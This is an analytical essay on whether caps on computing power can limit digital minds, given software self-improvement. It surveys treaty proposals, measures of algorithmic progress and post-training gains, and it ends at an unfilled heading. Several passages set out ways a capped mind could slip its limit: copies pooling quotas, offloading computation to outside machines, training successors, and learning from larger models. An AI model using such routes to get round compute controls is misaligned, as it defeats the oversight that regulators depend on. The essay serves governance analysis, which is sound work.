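# Algorithmic self-improvement on a fixed compute budget, and whether hardware caps can limit a mind's ability

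## What a limit on computing power fixes and what it leaves open

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It could be an AI system or an emulated brain, which is a program, not yet built, that reproduces the working of a particular human brain. Loosely speaking, a digital mind's ability is the product of its hardware and its software. A faster machine lets the same program do more thinking in an hour, and a better program gets more out of each calculation on the same machine.

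Most proposals for restraining powerful AI target the hardware. Aguirre gives the usual reason in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), an essay against building superhuman AI. Software spreads at almost no cost and anyone can alter it in an instant, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and made by a handful of firms. A hardware cap is a legal or technical limit on the chips or operations that a mind or developer may use, but it doesn't restrict changes to the program. If a mind, or the people who maintain it, can keep finding better ways to use the same chips, its ability can rise while its hardware stays at the limit.

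The case for rationing computing power among minds, and not just among companies, would start with how unequal those minds could be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. They think a digital mind with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than a person, perhaps millions, given enough hardware. At first, doubling its speed would take close to twice the hardware. Minds could also differ in size, from something insect-like to one that performs more computation than all of humanity. And software can be copied exactly and quickly, so a mind that could pay for the hardware could make a great many copies of itself, each with a plausible claim to a vote.

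Shulman and Bostrom discuss limits on reproduction and on the voting power of copies, but they do not propose limits on computing power, and quotas for digital persons remain hypothetical. The caps drafted so far apply to states, companies and researchers who build AI systems, and the measurements of the gains from better software also come from AI systems. Nobody knows how far those measurements apply to an emulated brain. Developers train AI models from scratch at many different sizes and can plot performance against computation. An emulation would start as a copy of a finished brain, and there is no such curve for it.

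### Three kinds of cap

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A job's size is measured in total FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" can mean either the total or the rate, which causes a fair amount of confusion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of limits on computing power, uses the total as a stand-in for what a trained system might be able to do, and the rate as a stand-in for a computer cluster's capacity to train one.

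One kind of cap limits the total operations used in training. Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, the stored numbers that determine what the model does. Inference is running the finished model. The most detailed example of such a cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and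 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many had public weights, so the treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could still stop large modifications.

A second kind of limit applies to the chips that someone holds. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a ceiling of 5,000 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), enough for five of Nvidia's H100 chips or 16 of the older A100s. The MIRI draft similarly requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and the chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

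The third kind limits a running mind's operations per second and is the closest to a quota for a digital person. Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for AI systems, along with a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output. His limits are high because they are meant to rule out runaway superintelligence. A rate of 10^20 FLOP/s is about that of a hundred thousand H100s. A quota meant to keep digital persons roughly on par with each other would presumably be far lower, though nobody knows how much computation a person-like mind needs.

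A limit on total operations that renews each month is in effect a speed limit, except that its holder can save up operations for a few weeks and then use them faster. Barnett also describes a budget of 10^21 FLOP per month for a researcher or developer. Spread evenly over the month, that is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or two-fifths of what one H100 can do running continuously.

### A running quota also limits training

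Suppose a digital mind has a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s, about what one H100 delivers (the MIRI draft rates the chip at 990 TFLOP/s in the standard 16-bit number format). The mind wants to retrain itself, or train a successor, with 10^24 operations. Dividing the total by the rate gives the time:

10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years.

Training would take that long even if it used every operation and left none for thinking. If the mind spends half its quota on ordinary life, training takes 63 years. Scher and colleagues use the same arithmetic to set their limit on unmonitored chips. They estimate that 16 H100s, using a faster 8-bit format and busy half the time, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

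| Computing rate | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (ban on retraining older models) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, about one H100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues assume | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, Aguirre's limit | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | under 3 hours |

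So a running quota limits training only if it is low. At Aguirre's rate, a system could do the amount of training the treaty forbids in a few hours, which is one reason to limit the total separately. A quota of 10^15 FLOP/s would put training a large model from scratch out of reach for decades, but a system could still use 10^22 operations to adjust itself in under four months.

Number formats and copying could each undo the calculation. A chip performs more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers, so a quota has to specify which format it counts. A thousand copies of the mind, each with its own quota of 10^15 FLOP/s, could together perform 10^24 operations in under twelve days if they could split the work efficiently. The MIRI draft guards against such pooling by treating chips networked to work together as a single cluster. A quota for persons would need an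 equivalent rule or a limit on copies.

### Measuring what better software is worth

Researchers compare a software improvement with a hardware increase by estimating how much extra hardware would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this measure the compute-equivalent gain. They train a model with compute C and record its score on a test. They add the improvement, keep C the same, and record the new score. Then they estimate C′, the compute that would have reached the new score without the improvement. The gain is C′ divided by C.

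In an invented example, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP answers 60 per cent of the questions on a mathematics test. A better training method raises the score to 70 per cent with the same compute. The old method would have needed 5 × 10^22 FLOP to reach 70 per cent, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. The new model in the example used 10^22 FLOP of actual compute and has 5 × 10^22 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the old method. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which studied programs that recognise images. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates effective compute from two parts, parameters and text. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly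 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the quantity of text, so an advance can make each parameter or each piece of text count for more. If each parameter counts for twice as much and each piece of text for two and a half times as much, effective compute rises fivefold with the same machine and running time.

After the fivefold gain, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that once required 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can also match the best model that the old methods allowed under the limit with only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The same threshold therefore permits more capable models than before. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expect that regulators will have to keep revising such thresholds, partly for this reason.

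One weakness of the measure is that it depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that further training on human examples and ratings improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but gave no gain on many other language tests. A gain of 5 on a mathematics test therefore does not mean that a mind is five times more capable in general.

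Compute-equivalent gain is also measured in training compute, whereas a running quota restricts inference. Davidson and colleagues describe a method in which a model writes 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and a second program picks the best. On one benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but running the model took 200 times as much compute. A company with spare chips may find that worthwhile, but a mind on a fixed quota would take 200 times as long over each problem. The improvements that matter most to such a mind get a better answer from the same number of operations, or the same answer from fewer, and the compute-equivalent gain alone does not distinguish these from other improvements.

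The same algorithmic improvement can help a lot in a large training run and little in a small one, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain as a function of compute rather than as a single number.

### The loophole, premise by premise

The argument that a hardware cap leaves ability open has three premises:

1. A hardware cap fixes how much computation a mind can perform, per second and therefore over any given period.
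2. A mind's ability depends on its software as well as on how much computation it performs.
3. Its software can improve without more hardware.

Therefore a mind can become more able while keeping to the cap.

Premise 1 describes a cap that works. People who doubt it are questioning whether the cap can be enforced, since inspectors might not find hidden chips and copies might pool their quotas. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

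Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, and the people who want the strictest caps are among those who believe it most firmly. Scher and colleagues argue that AI systems would keep improving through better algorithms if only compute were limited, so their proposed treaty also restricts research. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms might mean his limits have to be lowered, or might make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

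The disagreement is over premise 3, which combines two claims. The first, which Barnett's evidence addresses, is that somebody can *discover* better software without more hardware. He catalogued 36 innovations used to train two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later large-scale checks, so the total computing power used was higher. But researchers under a cap would use computing power more sparingly than those he studied. This is decent evidence about small laboratories, but weaker evidence about a single mind limited to one chip, which it also needs for the rest of its life. A capped mind can also adopt a better method published by anyone with a larger machine,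 provided that installing it does not take a large training run.

The other claim is that better software *helps* on hardware that has not grown. Gundlach and colleagues are the main dissenters. Most of the historical efficiency gain they could account for came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, and they conclude that gains of this kind require continued investment in compute. If they are right, a mind on fixed hardware would miss much of the gain the field has seen. Their experiments used tiny models, of at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to the sizes that companies use. They also do not claim that the gain at fixed compute is zero, and they found some improvements that help by about the same factor at every size they tested.

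Premise 3 therefore survives in a weak form, which is enough to make the argument valid. It establishes only that *some* improvement is possible under a cap, not how much. Heim and Koessler doubt that enhancements that take little compute, added after training, will let a model catch up with rivals that had orders of magnitude more compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that compute and algorithms are complementary inputs, so a trend in which both grew cannot be projected far ahead when only one is growing. The premises would be true whether software could multiply a capped mind's effective compute by 3 or by 10,000. A quota would still keep minds on the same hardware close in ability if the multiple were 3, but it might not if the multiple were 10,000.

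## How a mind can become more able on the same machine

A digital mind on a fixed machine can improve itself, or it can build a better mind and hand over the machine. Only the first is plainly self-enhancement, because a mind that trains a successor is no more able than it was before. The two may look alike from outside, since the same chips produce more ability either way. If the old mind keeps running alongside its successor, they have to share the machine's compute quota.

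It is not always clear whether a mind has improved itself or made a new one. A mind that starts keeping notes is surely the same mind, but one that retrains itself until most of its weights have changed is harder to classify. A law that allowed self-improvement but restricted the making of new minds would need a rule for such cases.

### Faster code and fewer bits

Low-level code controls the order in which a chip does its arithmetic and where it keeps the numbers in the meantime. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so rewriting this code can make a mind faster without changing its weights. A well-known example is FlashAttention, a more efficient way to do the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. It made some training runs three times as fast and sped up others by less, as Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes,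 who admits to having no experience training language models, guesses that such work might improve on a careless first version by a factor of 20. Many months later, with the easy gains gone, perhaps a factor of 3 would still be available.

Writing faster code takes programmers' time once and adds nothing to the running cost. The gain has a firm limit, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. If chips are busy half the time, as Scher and colleagues assume in their treaty calculations, faster code can at most double the work they do. This lets a mind think faster when the cap limits the number of chips, because each chip performs more operations. It doesn't help when the cap limits the number of operations performed, because the mind just reaches the limit sooner.

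Lower precision, which engineers call quantisation, means storing each weight with fewer bits. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, or 640 billion bits. Ignoring the working memory that a mind needs while it thinks, the chip can hold:

640 billion bits ÷ 16 bits per weight = 40 billion weights

640 billion bits ÷ 4 bits per weight = 160 billion weights

A mind with 40 billion weights could therefore shrink to 20 GB and use the other 60 GB for a longer working memory or for three more copies of itself. Or the chip could hold a mind with four times as many weights. The extra 120 billion weights would have to be trained, so the larger mind would be a successor. It would also need about four times as many operations per word, so at the same number of operations per second it would run at about a quarter of the speed.

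Lower precision reduces quality. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so a 4-bit weight is a crude rounding of the original. How much ability is lost depends on the model and on how carefully engineers do the rounding. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model partly at low precision and still got strong performance, as Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), so the loss can be small when developers design the training around it. That is weaker evidence about rounding a finished mind, whose weights were not adjusted for low precision during training. Someone would have to run the same tests on that mind before and after rounding, and an emulated person might reasonably want more reassurance than a test score. The saving also runs out quickly, because going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings and only two more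 are possible before reaching the minimum of 1 bit.

### Gains made after training

A finished model can still improve a good deal. Davidson and colleagues went through published results on 14 techniques that developers apply after the main training. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain for most of them, along with the cost of installing and running each one. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, though they ranged from nothing at all on some tests to the 3,900-fold figure for instruction following. Installing a technique usually took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Some examples:

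| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Writing out reasoning step by step | About 9 on some tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 |
| An agent that explores many attempts and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
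| Further training on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| Further training on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | 1 |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

These figures come from models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their products, so a current mind cannot get the same gains again. The estimates were rough even at the time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could not tell how much the techniques would help in combination. They also warn that the original researchers may have chosen tests that favored their methods.

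The changes that take the least compute leave the weights alone and alter the scaffolding, meaning the programs, tools and memory files around the model. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes and saves a short program for each action it masters, then combines these programs to perform more complicated actions. Stored notes like these suit a mind on a compute quota very well, because it can do the thinking once and reuse the result. Another method searches a database for passages that resemble the text the model is working on, which adds less than 10 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. On one collection of text, this improved performance as much as a 43-fold increase in training compute would have, but on two other tests it made almost no difference.

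Toolformer, the tool-using model in the table, has 6.7 billion weights and beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. It was no better at translation, even though it had a translation tool. A search engine runs on somebody else's computer. If the quota doesn't count that computation, a mind can get round its limit by having other machines do the work.

Continued work on a scaffold does not necessarily improve it. Vaughan's *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) describes a test of one model inside 35 successive releases of the same coding scaffold. The model solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the tasks, with no statistically significant upward trend, but with only 50 tasks the test could have missed a slow improvement. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold has a large effect on performance, but they measured it against a single standard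 scaffold and had too little data to see a trend. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), two specialised coding scaffolds did no better than the evaluators' default ones. I think these results suggest that a good scaffold performs much better than a bad one, but that further revisions to a good one may add very little.

Further training changes the weights. It suits a running quota because the mind needs the same amount of compute to run afterwards. The most literal example of self-improvement in the table is the model that trained on its own coding puzzles. It wrote puzzles, proposed solutions, ran them and trained on those that worked, after which the improved model could write more puzzles. Suppose a mind took 10^24 operations to train and has a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s. Training on its own puzzles, at 0.04 per cent of the original training compute, would take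 less than five days of its whole quota, plus the time to write and check the puzzles. Further training on the scale of the cleaned science papers, at 10 per cent, would take more than three years and reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 operations for retraining older models.

This route is limited by a shortage of material worth learning. Code is convenient because a computer can test it by running it. In a related experiment, where a larger model wrote the solutions, training on checked solutions raised a small model's score by about 31 percentage points, compared with 14 for unchecked ones. A mind trying to become a better judge of character would have no such test.

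### Longer thinking

A mind can reach a better answer by thinking longer, which takes more operations. A cap on operations per second allows this, because the mind computes at the same rate for longer. A limit on the total computation behind an answer, like the one Aguirre proposes, would restrict this.

The increase in computation can be much larger than the 200-fold needed to choose among 100 candidate solutions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AlphaCode, a system that writes candidate programs for a problem and submits a few of them, gained more from generating a thousand times as many candidates than it would have from 100 times the training compute. With a thousand times as many candidates, a problem that normally took a mind one minute would take almost 17 hours.

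More recent models learn to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates that this improved results on three tests of mathematics and science as much as using around 10 times the training compute would have. Epoch AI's researchers think the reasoning models took less than 20 per cent more compute to train.

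Researchers separated the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users switch extended thinking off. Even with it off, the newer model did better than the older one. About half the improvement came from the reasoning training and half from the longer thinking. The two gains multiply, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

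Those halves differ greatly in value for a mind on a compute quota. With extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much text as the older one, a modest rise in compute use. Extended thinking then multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. An answer that took one minute would take 10 to 20 minutes, and the mind would give proportionally fewer answers in a day.

The estimate is shaky because the plausible range for the gain runs from 1 to 100, and the Claude comparison relies on a guess that the newer model is essentially the older one with reasoning training added. Epoch AI still regards it as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some tests.

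### Building a successor

Training a mind again from scratch allows changes that are hard to make to a finished one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model released about five years later. The two used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model has roughly a ninth as many weights and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Better data probably explains much of this kind of progress, because developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text or text that other models write for training. If a larger model writes the text, the comparison leaves out the compute used to write it.

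Nanochat, a small training project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes guesses, without having checked in detail, that this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from faster code. The last three, all software, multiply to a factor of 100. A forum reply to his essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that he underrates the learning methods, and puts a single newer training algorithm, Muon, at about a factor of 2.

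Whether a capped mind could train a successor depends on the successor's size. Nanochat takes three hours to train on eight H100s, so a single H100 could train it in about a day, but the result is only as good as a model from 2019. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would be 318 years on one chip. Josephson points out that this was remarkably little, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had needed about 31 million hours on more powerful chips.

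Part of DeepSeek's saving came from a sparse architecture, or mixture of experts. The designers divide much of the network into blocks, and for each word a small switching network selects a few of them. The other blocks perform no calculation. Byrnes puts the gain in efficiency at a factor of 2 or 3. All the weights still have to sit in memory, however, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them, which would fill 17 chips of 80 GB at 16 bits per weight and five chips at 4 bits. A sparse architecture therefore suits a cap on operations per second but not a cap on the number of chips. Designers normally choose the architecture before training, so a mind without a sparse one would usually have to build a successor that has it.

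Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 40 per cent fewer weights, so it needed less compute to run. Training it took only 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation makes a successor when the student is a new network, as DistilBERT was, but it can also improve an existing model. In the table's last example, a 13-billion-weight model learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT, which had probably taken ten times as much compute to train.

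Davidson and colleagues point out that distillation cannot improve the largest models, because nobody has a better model to teach them. For a mind under a cap, the teacher would usually have to run on a bigger machine, so the capped mind could benefit from hardware it isn't allowed to own. A mind can partly avoid the need for a teacher by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training itself to reach the same conclusion quickly. In a similar experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on its own written reasoning, and it improved on several tests of mathematics and reasoning. The mind does the long thinking once, during training, and afterwards answers similar questions at closer to its usual speed.

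### A memory for digits but not for letters

A person can also perform much better on much the same hardware. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a volunteer, SF, who practised repeating lists of random digits. An experimenter read out one digit per second, and SF repeated the list in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got it right and one digit shorter if he got it wrong. SF started at an average of 7 digits and could manage 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

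SF made little progress for four days and said that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day he passed 10 digits. He was a very good long-distance runner and had begun to treat the digits as race times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages and dates for the groups that could not be times. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports a test of whether this method explained his improvement. His score fell by about 20 per cent on lists that contained no possible running times and rose by more than 25 per cent on lists made up entirely of them.

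Codes alone weren't enough. Another volunteer, who turned digits into dates and times of day, got stuck at about 18 digits because she had no system for keeping the groups in order. SF planned a hierarchy of groups before each list and filed his codes in it. This let him use his ample long-term memory to make up for his limited short-term memory.

SF's short-term memory doesn't seem to have grown. Chase and Ericsson reported in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (1979) that when they switched him from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span dropped back to about six consonants. A second runner learned SF's method and reached 68 digits, and his span for consonants did not increase either. These are only two people, and practice changes a brain physically, so their hardware was not fixed in the way a chip is. But practice that raised digit span tenfold did not measurably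 raise consonant span, even though the two tasks are very similar.

SF's gain was narrow. A general gain would also have raised his span for letters and other things he had never practised. Testing him only on digits would have badly overestimated how much his memory had improved. Many of the gains in the table were narrow too, but reasoning training is broader. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across its collection of tests and found essentially no improvement on only about 10 per cent of them. However, most tests like those in the collection have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training suits such tasks best.

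Narrow gains can still add up. SF could presumably have spent another few hundred hours working on a code for letters. The second runner easily learned the digit system from him, though he still needed hundreds of practice sessions. A digital mind might be able to skip the practice by copying the notes, or even the altered weights, of a similar mind that had already done it.

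## How fast the computation needed for a given ability has fallen

Researchers usually measure the overall progress of AI software, not the contribution of each technique. They pick a level of performance and work out how much compute developers needed to reach it with each year's methods. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, the leading image-recognition program of 2012, as their standard. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that by 2019 matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months.

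The measured rate depends on the performance standard chosen. An easy standard makes better algorithms look unimportant, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. Algorithms seem to account for nearly all progress when the standard is hard, because early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it. One remedy is to fit a curve to many models at once, which in effect averages over all possible standards. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition in 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), this method requires a lot of data and assumes a particular mathematical form that is unlikely to be exactly right.

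### From a scaling law to a doubling time

For language models, the usual measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that loss follows a fairly regular pattern, called a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from using too little text. A, B, α and β are constants. If β is 0.37, for example, doubling the text reduces the third term by about 23 per cent.

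Ho and colleagues added time to this formula in their 2024 paper. They replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow each year even when the real ones stay the same:

N_eff = N × e^(at)

D_eff = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since some reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement for parameters and text. Since training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute is:

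C_eff = 6 × N_eff × D_eff = C × e^((a + b)t)

It has doubled when e^((a + b)t) equals 2, which gives a doubling time of:

T = ln 2 ÷ (a + b) ≈ 0.693 ÷ (a + b)

Suppose better methods double the value of each parameter every two years (a ≈ 0.35) and the value of each piece of text every year (b ≈ 0.69). Then a + b is about 1.04, and effective compute doubles every eight months.

Nobody can observe a and b directly. If the amount of text stays constant, the third term shrinks at a yearly rate of β × b. The researchers estimate that rate and β from the data, then divide the rate by β to get b. If their estimate of β is too low, their estimate of b will be too high.

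Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of the formula to some 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and chose among them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given ability halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central figure but a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

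Even at that pace, larger training runs mattered more than better methods. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and more text. Extrapolating their rate across 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute used in training grew about a millionfold. They are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

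### Good laboratories and big training runs

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories' methods plainly differ, and that laboratories choose how much compute and text to use partly based on how good those methods are. A forum reply to Byrnes's essay on algorithmic progress gives an example. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense using about a tenth of the compute. DeepMind may have had better methods than the later developers, or, as Byrnes suggests, more books to train on.

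The resulting error can go in either direction. If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the fit attributes the methods' effect to the text, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If they use less text, the errors are reversed. Both cases are plausible, because a skilled laboratory might be good at gathering text or might be able to beat its rivals without as much of it. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between good methods and more text was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

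Whitfill also has some evidence that the real estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where researchers keep the methods the same and vary the amount of text, β is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04, which would mean that doubling the text removes only 3 per cent of the third term. Dividing by a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If this applied to the whole rate, the doubling time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

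Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different methods and individual cases give similar answers. Comparing GPT-3 with the much newer gpt-oss-20b, for instance, suggests a two- to fivefold gain per year. I find this only partly reassuring, since Whitfill's objection applies to nearly every estimate that relies on models developers chose to build. Ho and Whitfill's joint paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that researchers should run experiments. These can train old and new methods on the same amounts of compute, so developers' choices no longer affect the comparison.

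### Estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round part of the problem. They combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its highest setting, scores 2.65. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln C + q

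The slope k is how much capability extra compute buys, and q is the quality of the software. To estimate k they looked only within families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data at several sizes. Differences in method between laboratories therefore could not distort the slope. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models q rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply compute by:

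e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k is the weak point, because only three model families had enough data to calculate it. All three were Meta's Llama models, 12 in total. They imply yearly gains of fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. Nobody knows why the newest family's figure is so high.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, who is also the draft treaty's first author, used an index that averages ten tests. For each of several scores, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by his judgement of which lines to trust was about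 60. His overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

The individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but Scher says nobody had improved algorithms tenfold in that week. A critic in the comments argued that a few wasteful models like Grok 3 were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

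Ho reviewed all of these estimates for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. His best guess is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, though he admits he might give a different number on another day. The guess troubles him because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, and their designs don't look different enough for that. He suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain, and that some older innovations have become more useful as training runs grew. Part of the apparent gain may also come from researchers typically leaving out the compute that larger models use to write training text.

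### The cost of running a model

A model can take less compute to train without taking less to run. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, but it cost more to use because it wrote many more words before answering, at a similar price per word. A mind with a cap on its operations per second would answer more slowly if it changed in the same way.

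In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the amount of text it read and wrote, including its reasoning, by the price on the day. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models that offered the best value. Earlier researchers had found that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but they measured the price per unit of text and so missed that answers were getting longer.

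The price of a given ability can fall because of competition, cheaper chips or better software. To exclude the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at models with public weights, which any company can run and which therefore sell close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3 times a year. This estimate is an imprecise guide for a mind on capped hardware, because companies can also lower prices by keeping their chips busier, which doesn't reduce the number of operations needed.

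The pace also depended heavily on the level of ability. On a test of difficult science questions, before any of these corrections, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and by a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest.

The "densing law" uses another measure, ability per parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model, and divided this by the given model's actual parameter count. It found that the best ratio among open models doubled roughly every three months, which is more than tenfold a year. Smaller models take less compute to run, so this trend would help a mind on a small machine. However, developers can also pack more ability into a small model by training it for much longer, so ability per parameter can rise with no gain in training efficiency. Some of the saving is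 also lost if the small model needs many more words to reach an answer.

### Similar rates with different causes

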